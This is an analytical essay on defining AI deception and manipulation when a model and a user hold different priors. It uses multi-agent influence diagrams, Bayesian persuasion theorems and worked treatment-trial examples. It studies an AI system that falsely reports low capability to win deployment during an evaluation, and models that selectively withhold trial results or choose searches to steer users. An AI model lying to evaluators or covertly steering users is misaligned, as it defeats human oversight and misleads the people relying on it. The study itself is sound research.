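In the war game, both sides know the payoffs, the initial probabilities and each other's policies. A user and a model may disagree about much more than the probability of one event. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which are closely related to structural causal games, to agents who have different beliefs about which game they are playing.

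In Foxabbott and colleagues' framework, a *subjective model* contains a diagram of a game and, for each agent, a probability distribution over subjective models. Like Harsanyi's definition of types, this definition is harmlessly circular and produces endless beliefs about beliefs. One of the subjective models is the objective model, which describes the actual game and the agents' actual beliefs. They note that it could instead represent the beliefs of whoever is analysing the situation.

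The only restriction on the agents' beliefs is a coherence condition. Each agent must be certain of its own beliefs, so it gives probability 1 to subjective models in which it has exactly the beliefs it actually has. It can still be completely wrong about the game and about the other agents.

In the paper's main example, a human evaluates an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The system observes its capability and reports it as high or low, truthfully or not. The human then decides whether to deploy the system. The system gets a utility of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets a utility of 0 for not deploying it.

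| | The actual game | The game the AI system believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the human is testing | Honesty | Dangerous capability |
| What the human sees | The report and the capability | The report only |
| Human's payoff of 1 | Deploying an honest system | Deploying a low-capability system |
| Human's payoff of −5 | Deploying a dishonest system | Deploying a high-capability system |

Two subjective models are enough to describe everyone's beliefs. In the honesty-test model, which is the objective one, the human is certain of the honesty-test model and the AI system is certain of the capability-test model. In the capability-test model, both are certain of the capability-test model. The AI system therefore thinks it is common knowledge that the human is testing its capability, and the human knows that the system thinks this.

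The consistency condition for a common prior requires the prior probability of the honesty-test model to equal the AI system's average probability for that model. The system gives the honesty-test model probability 0 in both subjective models, so the prior must give it probability 0 and the capability-test model probability 1. This prior solves the equations, but the human's certainty about the honesty test could not come from updating it, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. So no common prior can give the actual situation a positive probability and produce these beliefs.

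According to *Data as Commodity*, Shmuel Zamir calls belief structures "highly inconsistent" when some player considers the true state impossible. Such cases are easier to detect than the disagreement about the treatment. Lipman's theorem does not rule out detecting them, because the human is certain of something to which the AI system gives zero probability, and an auditor could discover this from the first two levels of belief.

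### The likely outcome

If both sides understood the actual game, the AI system could report truthfully and the human could deploy it only after a truthful report. Each would get 1, and neither could do better by changing policy. In the game the system believes it is playing, one equilibrium is that it always reports low capability and the human deploys it whenever it does. The human would then get an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, which is better than never deploying it.

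The actual outcome is likely to combine the AI system's policy from one game with the human's policy from the other. The system always reports low capability. The human deploys it if its capability is low, but sees the lie and refuses if its capability is high.

| AI system's policy | Its average payoff in the game it believes in | Its average payoff in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| Always report low | 1 | 0.8 |
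| Report truthfully | 0.8 | 1 |

This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game. In the actual game, the system would do better by telling the truth. In the game the system believes it is playing, the human cannot follow the policy of checking the report, because the human doesn't see the system's capability.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their games always have a Nash equilibrium if the games are finite and the agents remember their earlier moves and observations. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given that agent's own beliefs. They doubt that this equilibrium predicts behavior well. A policy has to specify what the human would do even in the capability test, which the human knows is not happening. The human could therefore plan to decide at random whether to deploy the system in that test, without expecting to lose anything. The system would then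 have no reason to change its policy of always reporting low, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

But the AI system thinks the human believes in the capability test and wants to do well in it. It has no reason to expect the human to choose at random, since deploying the system would give the human 0.4 on average. The objection matters for deception as well as for prediction, because if the system expected the human to ignore its report, it could not intend the report to cause deployment, and the first condition for deception would not be met.

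Foxabbott and colleagues instead limit how many levels of belief an agent has, and work upward from the deepest level. They call the result a *recursive best response*. In the example, it takes three steps:

1. The AI system thinks the human expects truthful reports. A human who expected them in the capability test would deploy the system after a report of low capability and refuse after a report of high capability.
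2. Expecting this, the system always reports low.
3. The human foresees the system's policy, sees its actual capability, and deploys it only if the report is true.

Every choice is now the best one given the beliefs at that level, and the method predicts the outcome in the table. The prediction still depends on the starting assumption. Suppose high capability had a probability of 0.3. A human who expected the system to always report low would lose 0.8 on average by deploying it in the capability test, so they would refuse. A system that understood this could not expect its lie to work, but a system that thought the human trusted its reports would lie as before. So an investigator would need evidence about how the system models the evaluator's reasoning.

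*Hypergame theory*, which dates from the 1970s, also studies players who perceive different games. In *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) review 49 applications and find that layered versions of the theory are common in work on deception. However, a hypergame equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium in each of the perceived games, so it would not predict what happens in the evaluation. Basic hypergames also contain no credences, so they cannot represent the treatment example, in which the two sides agree about the choices and payoffs but not about the probability that the treatment works.

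### Whose model to use

Foxabbott and colleagues do not define deception. If we combine their framework with the definition from causal games, we have to decide which subjective model to use for each condition.

Intention should depend on the speaker's model. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a well-known example to show why. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nervousness, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him this way, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

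Ward and colleagues formally test for intention by comparing the agent's policy with an alternative, while fixing certain outcomes at the values they would have under the agent's own policy. If the alternative is then at least as good, and no smaller set of outcomes would have made it so, the agent intended those outcomes. Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects. For example, someone who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car, intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

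In the game the AI system believes it is playing, always reporting low gives it a payoff of 1 and honesty gives it 0.8. If deployment were certain, honesty would also give it 1, so the system intends to cause deployment. In the actual game, honesty is better even when no outcome is guaranteed, so comparing the two policies reveals no intention. An auditor who assumed that the system understood the evaluation might conclude that it wanted to avoid deployment whenever its capability was high.

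The listener's belief should come from the listener's own model. Suppose an AI system thinks that a human who reads its report will falsely believe the system's capability is low, but the actual human has seen that it is high.

Whether a belief is false does not depend on either party's model. In the evaluation, an investigator can check the system's capability. In the treatment example, nobody knows whether the treatment works, so the investigator may have to rely on their own opinion, which would introduce a third prior.

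Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their test, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this version agrees with the subjective one for an agent that always adapts optimally. For example, when a user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about taking aspirin, it told them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin, which suggests it had intended to get the user help.

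Another of their experiments shows how this test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, but more plausibly the extra sentence changed how GPT-4 interpreted the request. An observer who adds a sentence to fix one outcome may also give the model new evidence, and needs to know how the model interprets it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the observer and agent represent the situation in the same way.

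### Failed attempts, lucky truths and open disagreement

With these choices, the AI system in the evaluation attempts deception and fails. When its capability is high, it intends its report to cause deployment by making the human believe that its capability is low, which it does not believe itself. The human is not misled, so the traditional definition does not count the report as deception. A safety evaluator should still care about the attempt, because whenever the system was highly capable, the same policy would deceive a human who trusted the system's reports and could not see its capability.

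An attempt to deceive can also fail because the speaker is wrong about the world, as happens to Sartre's prisoner in *The Wall*. Suppose the trial is negative, which leaves the model with a credence of 0.077 that the treatment works, and the model falsely reports a positive trial so that its developer can make a sale. The user's credence moves to 0.923, and the user takes the treatment, which works. The model has deceived the user about the trial, but the belief it mainly aimed to exploit, that the treatment works, was true. If the model had said only that the treatment works, without mentioning a trial, the user's only false belief might have been about the model's own opinion. A model with a badly mistaken prior could try to mislead many users this way and leave them all with true beliefs about the treatment.

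In the third case, the listener already knows that the speaker disagrees, so it is hard to deceive them about the speaker's opinion. Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they would pay, each aware that the other does the same. On Carson's definition they are not lying, because neither guarantees the truth of what they say in such a setting. Roy Sorensen, who defines lying as asserting what one does not believe, thinks that negotiators can lie. Whether or not they are lying, neither negotiator acquires a false belief. Similarly, a user who knows that the model expects the treatment to fail learns little when the model merely asserts that it works.

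Evidence can persuade even a user who knows the speaker's opinion. Suppose the user and the model have both seen a negative trial of a treatment. The user now gives the treatment a 0.571 probability of working and plans to decline it, while the model gives it 0.077. The model then learns of a positive trial and truthfully reports it, because its developer earns money when users accept. The user's probability returns to 0.8, and they take the treatment, which fails. The model, whose own probability is now 0.2, has intentionally caused a false belief that it thinks is false, which meets the traditional definition of deception.

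But it is hard to see how this is deceptive. The user knows that the model started with a lower prior and that it still expects the treatment to fail. The trial is genuine, and the user would have reached 0.8 by reading it on their own. We might disapprove of the model's motive, but the model has concealed nothing relevant to whether the treatment works.

This could not happen if the model and the user shared a prior, because a full and truthful report would leave a user who has no private information with the same credence as the model. When priors differ, a speaker's disbelief no longer indicates that something is wrong with the message. Mahon's evidence condition might exclude the case, since the model did not produce the trial, but the three conditions for causal games do not exclude it.

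### Definitions without intention

Some researchers leave intention out of their definitions because they doubt that anyone can establish it for an AI model. *AI Deception* describes it as uncertain whether the reasoning a model writes before answering reveals genuine intentions. The three conditions in the paper's definition concern only the listener's belief, the listener's action and the speaker's benefit.

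Such a definition needs another way to separate deception from error. *AI Deception* suggests three signs that false information is strategic. The model produces it more often when doing so benefits the model, produces it consistently in similar situations, and thereby changes what people believe and do. A model that invents a reference because it lacks the real one has made an error, even if the user is impressed. But if it reliably invents references when they help it gain the user's trust, that counts as deception.

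An investigator could check for the first of these signs in the treatment example without knowing either party's prior, by varying whether the developer earns money from the treatment and seeing whether the model reports different trials. A model that omits negative trials only when the developer earns money is probably selecting its evidence for profit, while one that reports positive and negative trials equally readily in both conditions is not.

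Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that definitions of AI deception should keep less demanding versions of belief and intention. A generalised belief and a generalised desire are internal states that together guide a system's behaviour so that it tends to bring about what the system desires if the belief is true. Changing either state must be able to change the behaviour. A thermostat has both in a very limited form, because its heating depends on a measured temperature and a target that can vary separately. An alarm call that always makes an animal flee has neither, because it does not separate information from aims.

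On Thormann's definition, a system *strategically* deceives someone if its behaviour causes them to believe something false that the system believes, in a generalised sense, to be false. The behaviour must also result from the system's desire that they believe it and its belief that the behaviour will make them believe it. A thermostat cannot meet this definition because it has no beliefs about anyone else's beliefs.

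The main argument for including these states is that they distinguish deception from honest error. Suppose a language model has wrongly learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user asks about it, the model says it exists and links to a forum post. Thormann argues that behavioural definitions by Christian Tarsney and Leonard Dung could count this honest mistake as deception, since the answer moves the user away from the truth and may serve a goal of pleasing users.

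*AI Deception* also avoids this result for a single message, because it compares the user's belief with the model's, and they agree. Its definition doesn't require intention, but it still depends on what the model believes, which an investigator would have to find out. Over a longer conversation, its standard is the truth instead, so a model that kept defending the emoji and gained the user's approval as a result could count as deceptive even if it was sincere throughout.

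Thormann's approach handles failed attempts better than the survey's. In the evaluation, the human and the AI system have the same belief about the system's capability, so the survey's condition on beliefs does not hold and the lie is not deception. Thormann's separate category of *attempted* strategic deception covers both unsuccessful behaviour and beliefs that happen to be true, so it includes the system that misreads its evaluation and the seller whose treatment turns out to work. However, the survey's three signs are easier to test when nobody can inspect a model's internal states, and Thormann's all-or-nothing beliefs do not fit very well with a model that has a credence of 0.429.

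Researchers have begun to look for the internal states that Thormann describes. In one experiment that Thormann discusses, language models answered honestly or lied about true and false statements, and each combination produced a different pattern of internal activity. When the researchers replaced the activity in the network's last layers during lying with activity from honest answers, the models answered honestly. Other researchers could decode a story character's beliefs from a model's internal activity. Thormann does not think these results yet show that a model lies because it represents the effect on its listener. To test this, researchers could look for a representation of the listener gaining a false belief, interfere with it, and see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

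Even a successful test of this kind would not settle whether open disagreement counts as deception. The model that truthfully reports the second trial could represent the user as gaining a false belief, and send the report for that reason, without hiding the trial, its prior or its opinion.

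## Manipulation and predictable changes of belief

The model that truthfully reported a second trial to make a sale hid nothing relevant from the user, so it is hard to call its report deceptive. We might still call it manipulative, because manipulation need not involve a false statement or even a false belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by describing real recent crashes, and it treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

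### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues find four ingredients in existing definitions of manipulation, and a difficulty with each.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a chatbot trained on users' approval may have an incentive to sound authoritative even when it is wrong. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and there is a tiny chance that a system with random settings would behave manipulatively without having one.

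Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* when its behaviour comes from some reasoning or planning about how that behaviour will affect an objective. If manipulation doesn't require intent, a system that tries random actions during training could manipulate someone by accident. Requiring intent means we need a way to detect it, and researchers have not agreed on one.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions, though not necessarily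 their methods, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither.

Defining *harm* requires a baseline. We could compare people with how they were before the influence, but people change anyway, and a news service that keeps its readers informed does not harm them by changing their beliefs. We could instead estimate how they would have changed without the system, but someone must still judge which changes are bad, and in the treatment example the user and the model would disagree about that. Some researchers avoid this judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help a student learn.

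More recent definitions also classify the second trial differently. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of influence by how each affects the target's decision. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that make the target prefer the requested action. Deception supplies false information, and coercion changes the target's incentives through threats and costs. The model's report counts as persuasion under this scheme, whatever the model's motive.

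*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by AI as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. The same report could be manipulation if the user did not know that the developer profits from sales. The paper uses changes in belief to measure the effects of manipulation, but we cannot tell from the size of a change whether manipulation caused it. The user's credence would also have risen from 0.571 to 0.8 if an independent doctor had reported the trial.

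### Predicting which way a listener will move

Since these ingredients are hard to measure, one could instead use a test that needs only probabilities and treats influence as suspect if the speaker can predict which way it will move the listener. The rationale is that someone using a trick chooses the direction in advance, while genuine evidence could have come out either way.

We should apply the test to the speaker's policy for reporting evidence, before the speaker knows what the evidence will be, because a speaker who has already seen a positive trial can predict that reporting it will raise the listener's credence. The same is true of any teacher who knows the answer to a question.

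Suppose the model and the user share the prior of 0.8, and the model will report the trial truthfully whatever the result. Both give a positive result a probability of 0.65, which would take the user to 0.923. A negative result has a probability of 0.35 and would take the user to 0.571. The model's expectation of the user's posterior is

0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.571 = 0.8

When a speaker and a listener share a prior, the speaker cannot expect the listener's credence to rise or fall on average. This is the martingale property applied to someone else's beliefs. If P is the shared prior, W is the state in which a treatment works and *s* is a trial result, then the sum of P(*s*) × P(W | *s*) over all results is P(W). The speaker uses P(*s*) to predict the result, and the listener's credence after seeing it is P(W | *s*). The average equals P(W) because both come from the same distribution.

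The test also detects some dishonest policies. Suppose the model reports positive trials and conceals negative ones, and the user takes silence to mean there was no trial. Silence then leaves the user's belief at 0.8, and the model expects the user's belief to average 0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.88. If the user knew the policy, they would treat silence as a negative trial and the average would be 0.8. So under a common prior, a predictable change in belief shows that the listener has misunderstood how the speaker chooses messages.

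Even then, the test misses predictable changes in what people do. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, uses a standard example of a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Suppose that 20% of defendants are guilty and a prosecutor recommends convicting all of the guilty and 25% of the innocent. The judge knows this policy. The prosecutor therefore recommends convicting 40% of defendants, and the judge convicts them all because half are guilty. Without recommendations the judge would convict nobody, yet the judge's average credence in guilt is 20% either way.

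### An honest policy that fails the test

Now return the model's prior to 0.2. The user and the model still agree on where each result would take the user, but the model gives a positive trial a probability of only 0.35. It expects the user's posterior to average

0.35 × 0.923 + 0.65 × 0.571

which is about 0.69. The user still expects 0.8. A model that has promised to report the trial truthfully can therefore predict, by its own probabilities, that it will make the user less confident. The test would treat its honesty as suspect.

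The model could pass by being less honest. Suppose it reports every positive trial but conceals 71% of negative ones, and the user again takes silence to mean that there was no trial. By the model's probabilities, the user's credence now averages 0.8, where it started, because the concealment cancels the change that the model expected honest reporting to cause.

We could repair the test by using the listener's prior to predict the results. The honest policy then passes, because the average is 0.8, and the selective policy fails, because the average is about 0.86. This version fits the listener standard and works whatever the model's prior is, but it has two weaknesses.

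An investigator has to know the listener's prior. Rosenthal mainly asks what a prosecutor can do without knowing it. If she knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants, the prior probability of guilt could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. It would be 20% if earlier prosecutors sought as many convictions as possible, and 70% if they sought as many acquittals as possible.

The other weakness is that a dishonest policy can pass. Suppose the model never looks at a trial, but invents positive results 65% of the time and negative results the other 35%. A user who believes the reports will have an average credence of 0.8, so the policy passes. The repaired test can therefore expose some dishonest policies but cannot show that a policy is honest.

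### Deriving one posterior from the other

The model can predict the user's response so precisely because, given both priors, one party's posterior determines the other's. The user's odds always remain 16 times the model's. If *m* is the model's credence after some evidence and *u* is the user's, then

*u* = 16*m* / (1 + 15*m*)

Setting *m* to 0.429 gives 0.923, and setting it to 0.077 gives 0.571. The formula has no term for the trial, so it would hold for any other evidence whose likelihoods the two agreed on.

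Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, prove the general version for any finite number of states. The listener's posterior is found by multiplying the speaker's posterior for each state by the ratio of the listener's prior to the speaker's prior, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1. This works because both people multiply their priors by the same likelihoods. The method requires both people to give every state a positive probability and to agree on the likelihoods, an assumption that the next section drops.

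Disagreement therefore does not give a speaker new ways to change a listener's beliefs. Every pattern of posteriors that evidence can produce in people with different priors corresponds to a pattern for people with a common prior. Disagreement does change how likely the speaker and listener think each outcome is.

The formula also shows why the model expects the user's credence to fall. *u* rises with *m*, but more and more slowly. A positive trial raises the model's credence by 0.229 and the user's by only 0.123, while a negative trial lowers the model's by 0.123 and the user's by 0.229. The model expects its own credence to stay at 0.2 on average, so its expected gains and losses balance. The user's credence rises less and falls more than the model's, so on average it must go down.

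### Information validates the prior

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose there are two states, and two people know each other's priors and agree on the likelihoods. Each then expects evidence to move the other's credence, on average, toward their own prior but not past it, and more informative evidence to move it closer still.

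Here, one trial is "more informative" than another if we could reproduce the results of the worse trial by scrambling the results of the better one, without knowing whether the treatment works. For example, if a trial is right 90% of the time, reversing about 19% of its results would make it right 75% of the time.

The table applies the theorem to trials of different accuracy:

| Chance that the trial is right | User's average credence, as the model expects it | Model's average credence, as the user expects it |
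|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A trial that is right half the time gives no information, so neither the model nor the user changes their belief. A perfect trial would bring them into complete agreement, but each expects the result to support their own view. The model assigns an 80% probability to a perfect trial showing that the treatment fails, and the user assigns an 80% probability to it showing that the treatment works.

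An earlier version, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), gives a short proof for two states. It uses the curve that converts the model's posterior into the user's. More informative evidence spreads the model's possible posteriors further apart while keeping their average at 0.2. Because the user's curve flattens as it rises, this spread lowers the user's average posterior. For someone less confident than the model, the curve would steepen as it rises, and the average would go up.

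For two states, the theorem is equivalent to a result that Kartik and colleagues credit to Francetich and Kreps, that evidence on average raises a Bayesian's credence in a true claim. After an honest trial, the user's average credence that the treatment works is 0.835 if it does work and 0.659 if it doesn't, so on average the user moves towards the truth in both cases. The model predicts a fall because it assigns a high probability to the treatment failing. If the treatment in fact works, that prediction will probably be wrong.

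This is a serious problem for the original test. If the speaker and listener have different priors over two states, every informative trial that the speaker reports honestly produces a predictable change in the listener's belief, and more informative trials produce larger changes. An investigator who penalised predictable changes would push a model towards giving its users weak evidence.

The theorem also implies that both people expect their disagreement to shrink on average, although a particular result can widen it. If one person starts at 0.5 and the other at 0.2, a positive result from a trial with 75% accuracy moves them to 0.75 and 0.429, which widens the gap from 0.3 to 0.321.

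People's predictions partly follow this pattern. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, asked participants to predict how new information would change another person's confidence in factual statements, some of them politically charged. Participants knew the other person's prior and how accurate the information was. They expected no change on average when the other person shared their prior, and movement towards their own view otherwise. But they expected accurate information to have only slightly more effect than inaccurate information, mainly because they thought the other person would respond too little to its quality. An investigator who asks someone to predict a listener's reaction could therefore underestimate how far honest, high-quality evidence should move the listener.

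With three or more states, the theorem needs two further conditions. The ratio between the two people's priors must either only rise or only fall from the lowest state to the highest, and the possible results must be ordered so that better results always favour higher states. Two-state examples always meet both conditions. When the condition on priors fails, one person can expect a test to move the other's estimate past their own. In an example from the 2019 version, Anne's estimate of a quantity is 3.33 and Bob's is 2.67, and Anne expects a test to raise Bob's estimate to 3.56 on average.

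### The politician and the bureaucrat

Alonso and Câmara describe a case in which the speaker expects evidence to move the listener further away from her own view. A politician has proposed a project, and a bureaucrat must carry it out. Its value to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat puts in effort equal to his estimate of the value, while the politician wants as much effort as possible whatever the value is. They openly disagree about how valuable the project is likely to be:

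| | Value 1 | Value 1.5 | Value 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's prior | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat's prior | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.7 |

The politician has no private information, but she can design a public test of the project. She and the bureaucrat will both understand the design and see the result. She expects that a test revealing the exact value would lower the bureaucrat's estimate to 1.1 on average, so she chooses one that reveals only whether the value is 1.5.

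| Result | Politician's probability | Bureaucrat's probability | Bureaucrat's new estimate | Politician's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value is 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The value is not 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

If the value is not 1.5, the bureaucrat thinks it is probably 2 and the politician thinks it is almost certainly 1. The politician expects the bureaucrat's estimate to average 0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5, or 1.8. The bureaucrat expects it to average 0.6 × 1.83 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 1.7, the same as the bureaucrat's starting estimate.

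The priors meet the condition for Kartik and colleagues' theorem, but the test does not. The result "not 1.5" is consistent with both the best and worst values, so it is good news to one person and bad news to the other. This could not happen with only two states, because when both people accept the same likelihoods, the evidence always moves their credences in the same direction.

Alonso and Câmara prove that the example generalises. When there are at least three possible values and the listener's action equals his estimate, a speaker who wants a higher action can find a useful test for almost any pair of different priors. She looks for a test whose favourable results seem more likely to her than to the listener. If the two people in the example had shared a prior, no test could have changed the bureaucrat's average effort.

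*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) applies a related idea to AI systems that learn their goals from people. It calls a learning process *unriggable* if nothing the system does can change what it expects to learn on average. A system with a riggable process could choose its questions to get the answer it wanted. The choice of test is unriggable by the bureaucrat's prior, under which his estimate averages 1.7 for every design. It is riggable by the politician's prior, because she expects his estimate to average 1.1 with a fully revealing test, 1.7 with no test and 1.8 with the test she chose.

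### Whether the politician manipulates the bureaucrat

There is a good case that she does. She has an incentive to raise the bureaucrat's estimate, and she chose the test for that purpose. As she sees it, she is making a mistaken man more mistaken and getting him to work harder than the project warrants. She also left out the question that matters most to him, whether the value is 1 or 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that choosing which accurate information to present might be manipulative, as when food labels steer people towards thinking about health instead of taste.

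The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for ideal persuasion, which the encyclopedia also describes, support this case because they forbid appealing to reasons that the persuader does not accept. The politician hopes that "not 1.5" will give the bureaucrat a reason to work harder, but the politician herself regards it as a reason to think less of the project. In the treatment example, by contrast, a positive trial makes both the model and the user more confident.

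On the other hand, the politician does nothing covertly. The bureaucrat knows her prior, the design of the test and the result, and he can calculate that she expects his estimate to rise to 1.8. He doesn't expect to be misled, because by his own prior his estimate will stay at 1.7 on average, and some information is better than none. If he accepts the test on these terms, Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion. Smith and colleagues would too, because she supplies no false information and makes no threats. He can also reply that her complaint about his estimate assumes her prior is right, which is what they disagree about.

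The arguments against calling this manipulation seem stronger when everything is in the open, although they depend on the bureaucrat being free to ask for a better test. Suppose instead that the politician had falsely told him that she shared his prior. His estimate after each result would be the same, since she has no private information that her opinion could reveal. But he would think she had nothing to gain from the choice of test, so he would have less reason to ask why it could not distinguish a value of 1 from 2. Her influence would then depend on hiding her purpose, and it would be much more plausible to call it manipulation.

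An AI model has similar power when it decides which studies to look up for a user. It could report everything it found but choose its searches based on what it expected the results to lead the user to believe. An investigator who checked only whether the reports were accurate would miss this.

### Advisers who gather and withhold evidence

The politician and the bureaucrat differ in both their goals and their beliefs. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study an adviser who shares the decision maker's goals and differs only in their prior. The adviser can work to obtain evidence but may fail. If the search succeeds, the adviser can disclose the evidence or hide it but cannot falsify it. If the search fails, the adviser cannot prove that they found nothing.

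Suppose the decision is how much of a drug to give, and the loss from a wrong dose is the square of its distance from the best dose. On some scale, the decision maker's prior for the best dose is centred on 0 and the adviser's on 1, both with a variance of 1. The evidence is an estimate of the best dose whose error also has a variance of 1, so each of them ends up halfway between the estimate and their own prior mean.

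Without evidence, the decision maker chooses 0. The adviser expects a loss of 2 from this choice, with 1 coming from uncertainty about the best dose and 1 from the disagreement. If both see the evidence, the expected loss falls to 0.75, with 0.5 coming from the remaining variance and 0.25 from the remaining disagreement of 0.5. The adviser expects to gain 1.25 from the evidence. An adviser who agreed with the decision maker would expect to gain only 0.5, so the one who disagrees has more reason to look for it. Che and Kartik call the extra incentive the *persuasion* motive. It depends on the same reasoning as Kartik and colleagues' theorem. The adviser expects the evidence to move the decision maker from 0 to 0.5 on average, while the decision maker expects no movement on average.

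The disagreement also gives the adviser a reason to hide evidence. Whatever the estimate is, the adviser would prefer a dose 0.5 higher than the one the decision maker would choose after seeing it. The adviser therefore withholds a range of fairly low estimates, but discloses extremely low ones because withholding them would leave the dose too high even for the adviser.

A decision maker who understands this becomes suspicious of silence and chooses a dose below 0. The adviser then has a second reason to search, because having something to show avoids that suspicion. Che and Kartik call this avoiding *prejudice*.

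If the chance of finding evidence were fixed, the decision maker would do best with an adviser who shared their prior, because that adviser would disclose everything. When the chance depends on the adviser's effort, Che and Kartik prove that some difference of opinion is better than none. A small difference makes the adviser work harder to find evidence, and the benefit of that effort outweighs the loss from concealment.

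An adviser with a conflict of interest, who shares the decision maker's prior but always prefers a higher dose, has similar reasons to hide low estimates. But this adviser does not expect evidence to raise the decision maker's estimate on average, and so has no persuasion motive. If the evidence were public, the adviser would have no more reason to look for it than an unbiased adviser would.

These results imply that an AI model could withhold evidence even if it cared only about the user's welfare. Suppose again that the user and the model have both seen a negative trial, so the user plans to decline the treatment, and that there is a 50% chance the model has seen a second trial. If that trial was positive, reporting it would raise the user's probability to 0.8, and they would accept. The model's own probability is 0.2, so it expects accepting to harm the user and withholds the result. It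 would report the second trial if it was negative.

If the user knows about this policy, silence becomes weak evidence that the treatment works and raises the user's credence from 0.571 to 0.651, just below the 2/3 needed to accept it. If the chance of a second trial were 75%, silence would raise the credence to 0.712 and the user would take the treatment, so staying quiet would no longer protect them from what the model rates as a bad choice.

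If the user does not know about the policy and treats silence as no news, the concealment works. The model's influence is then intentional and covert, even though its motive is kind and it never says anything false. The repaired test detects this influence because, with a 50% chance of a second trial, the policy lowers the user's credence from 0.571 to an average of 0.51, calculated from the user's own probabilities. Full disclosure would have left the average at 0.571.

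## Disagreement about how messages are produced

The calculations in the last section required the user and the model to agree on how likely each trial result is in each state, as Alonso and Câmara assume. If the user and the model disagree about that too, a single honest report can move their beliefs in opposite directions.

Suppose the model truthfully reports that most patients in a trial developed a fever. The user thinks fever shows that the treatment has activated the immune system, and gives this result a probability of 0.75 if the treatment works and 0.25 if it fails. The model treats fever as a sign that the infection is spreading, so it assigns the result a probability of 0.25 if the treatment works and 0.75 if it fails.

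| | Prior | Likelihood ratio of the fever | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.8 | 3 | 0.923 |
| Model | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.077 |

The user's odds go from 16 to 144 times the model's. Two people who both started at 0.5 would end at 0.75 and 0.25, so agreeing about the treatment beforehand would not have prevented the disagreement.

The disagreement can also be about the speaker. Suppose a user thinks developers promote weak treatments hardest, and so expects the model to announce a positive trial with probability 0.9 if the treatment fails and 0.5 if it works. An honest report of a positive trial then lowers this user's credence that the treatment works from 0.8 to 0.690.

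The listener standard must now also specify whose likelihoods to use. By the user's likelihoods, the fever report left them with exactly the credence that reading the trial would have, but by the model's, their credence should have fallen to 0.571. Using the listener's likelihoods seems natural because the standard is meant to respect the listener's starting point. But then a model could select reports of fever because it expects the user to misread them, and no single report would violate the standard.

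### Why more data may not help

When the user and the model agreed on the likelihoods, five positive trials brought their beliefs close together. Savage argued in 1954 that informative evidence eventually leads any Bayesian to the truth, as long as they initially gave the truth some probability. Economists often use this argument to defend the common prior assumption, since people with long shared experience should end up agreeing. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that this defence is weak if people are even slightly unsure of the likelihoods.

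Suppose the user expects 76% of trials to be positive if the treatment works and 24% if it fails, while the model expects 74% and 26%. Each allows for an error of half a percentage point either way. Each also assigns a 1% probability that the trials are uninformative, in which case any share of positive results is equally likely whether or not the treatment works. They then see an unlimited number of trials.

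| Share of trials that are positive | User's final credence | Model's final credence |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | Nearly 1 | 0.2 |
| 74% | 0.8 | Nearly 1 |
| 26% | 0.8 | Nearly 0 |
| 24% | Nearly 0 | 0.2 |
| Well away from all of these | 0.8 | 0.2 |

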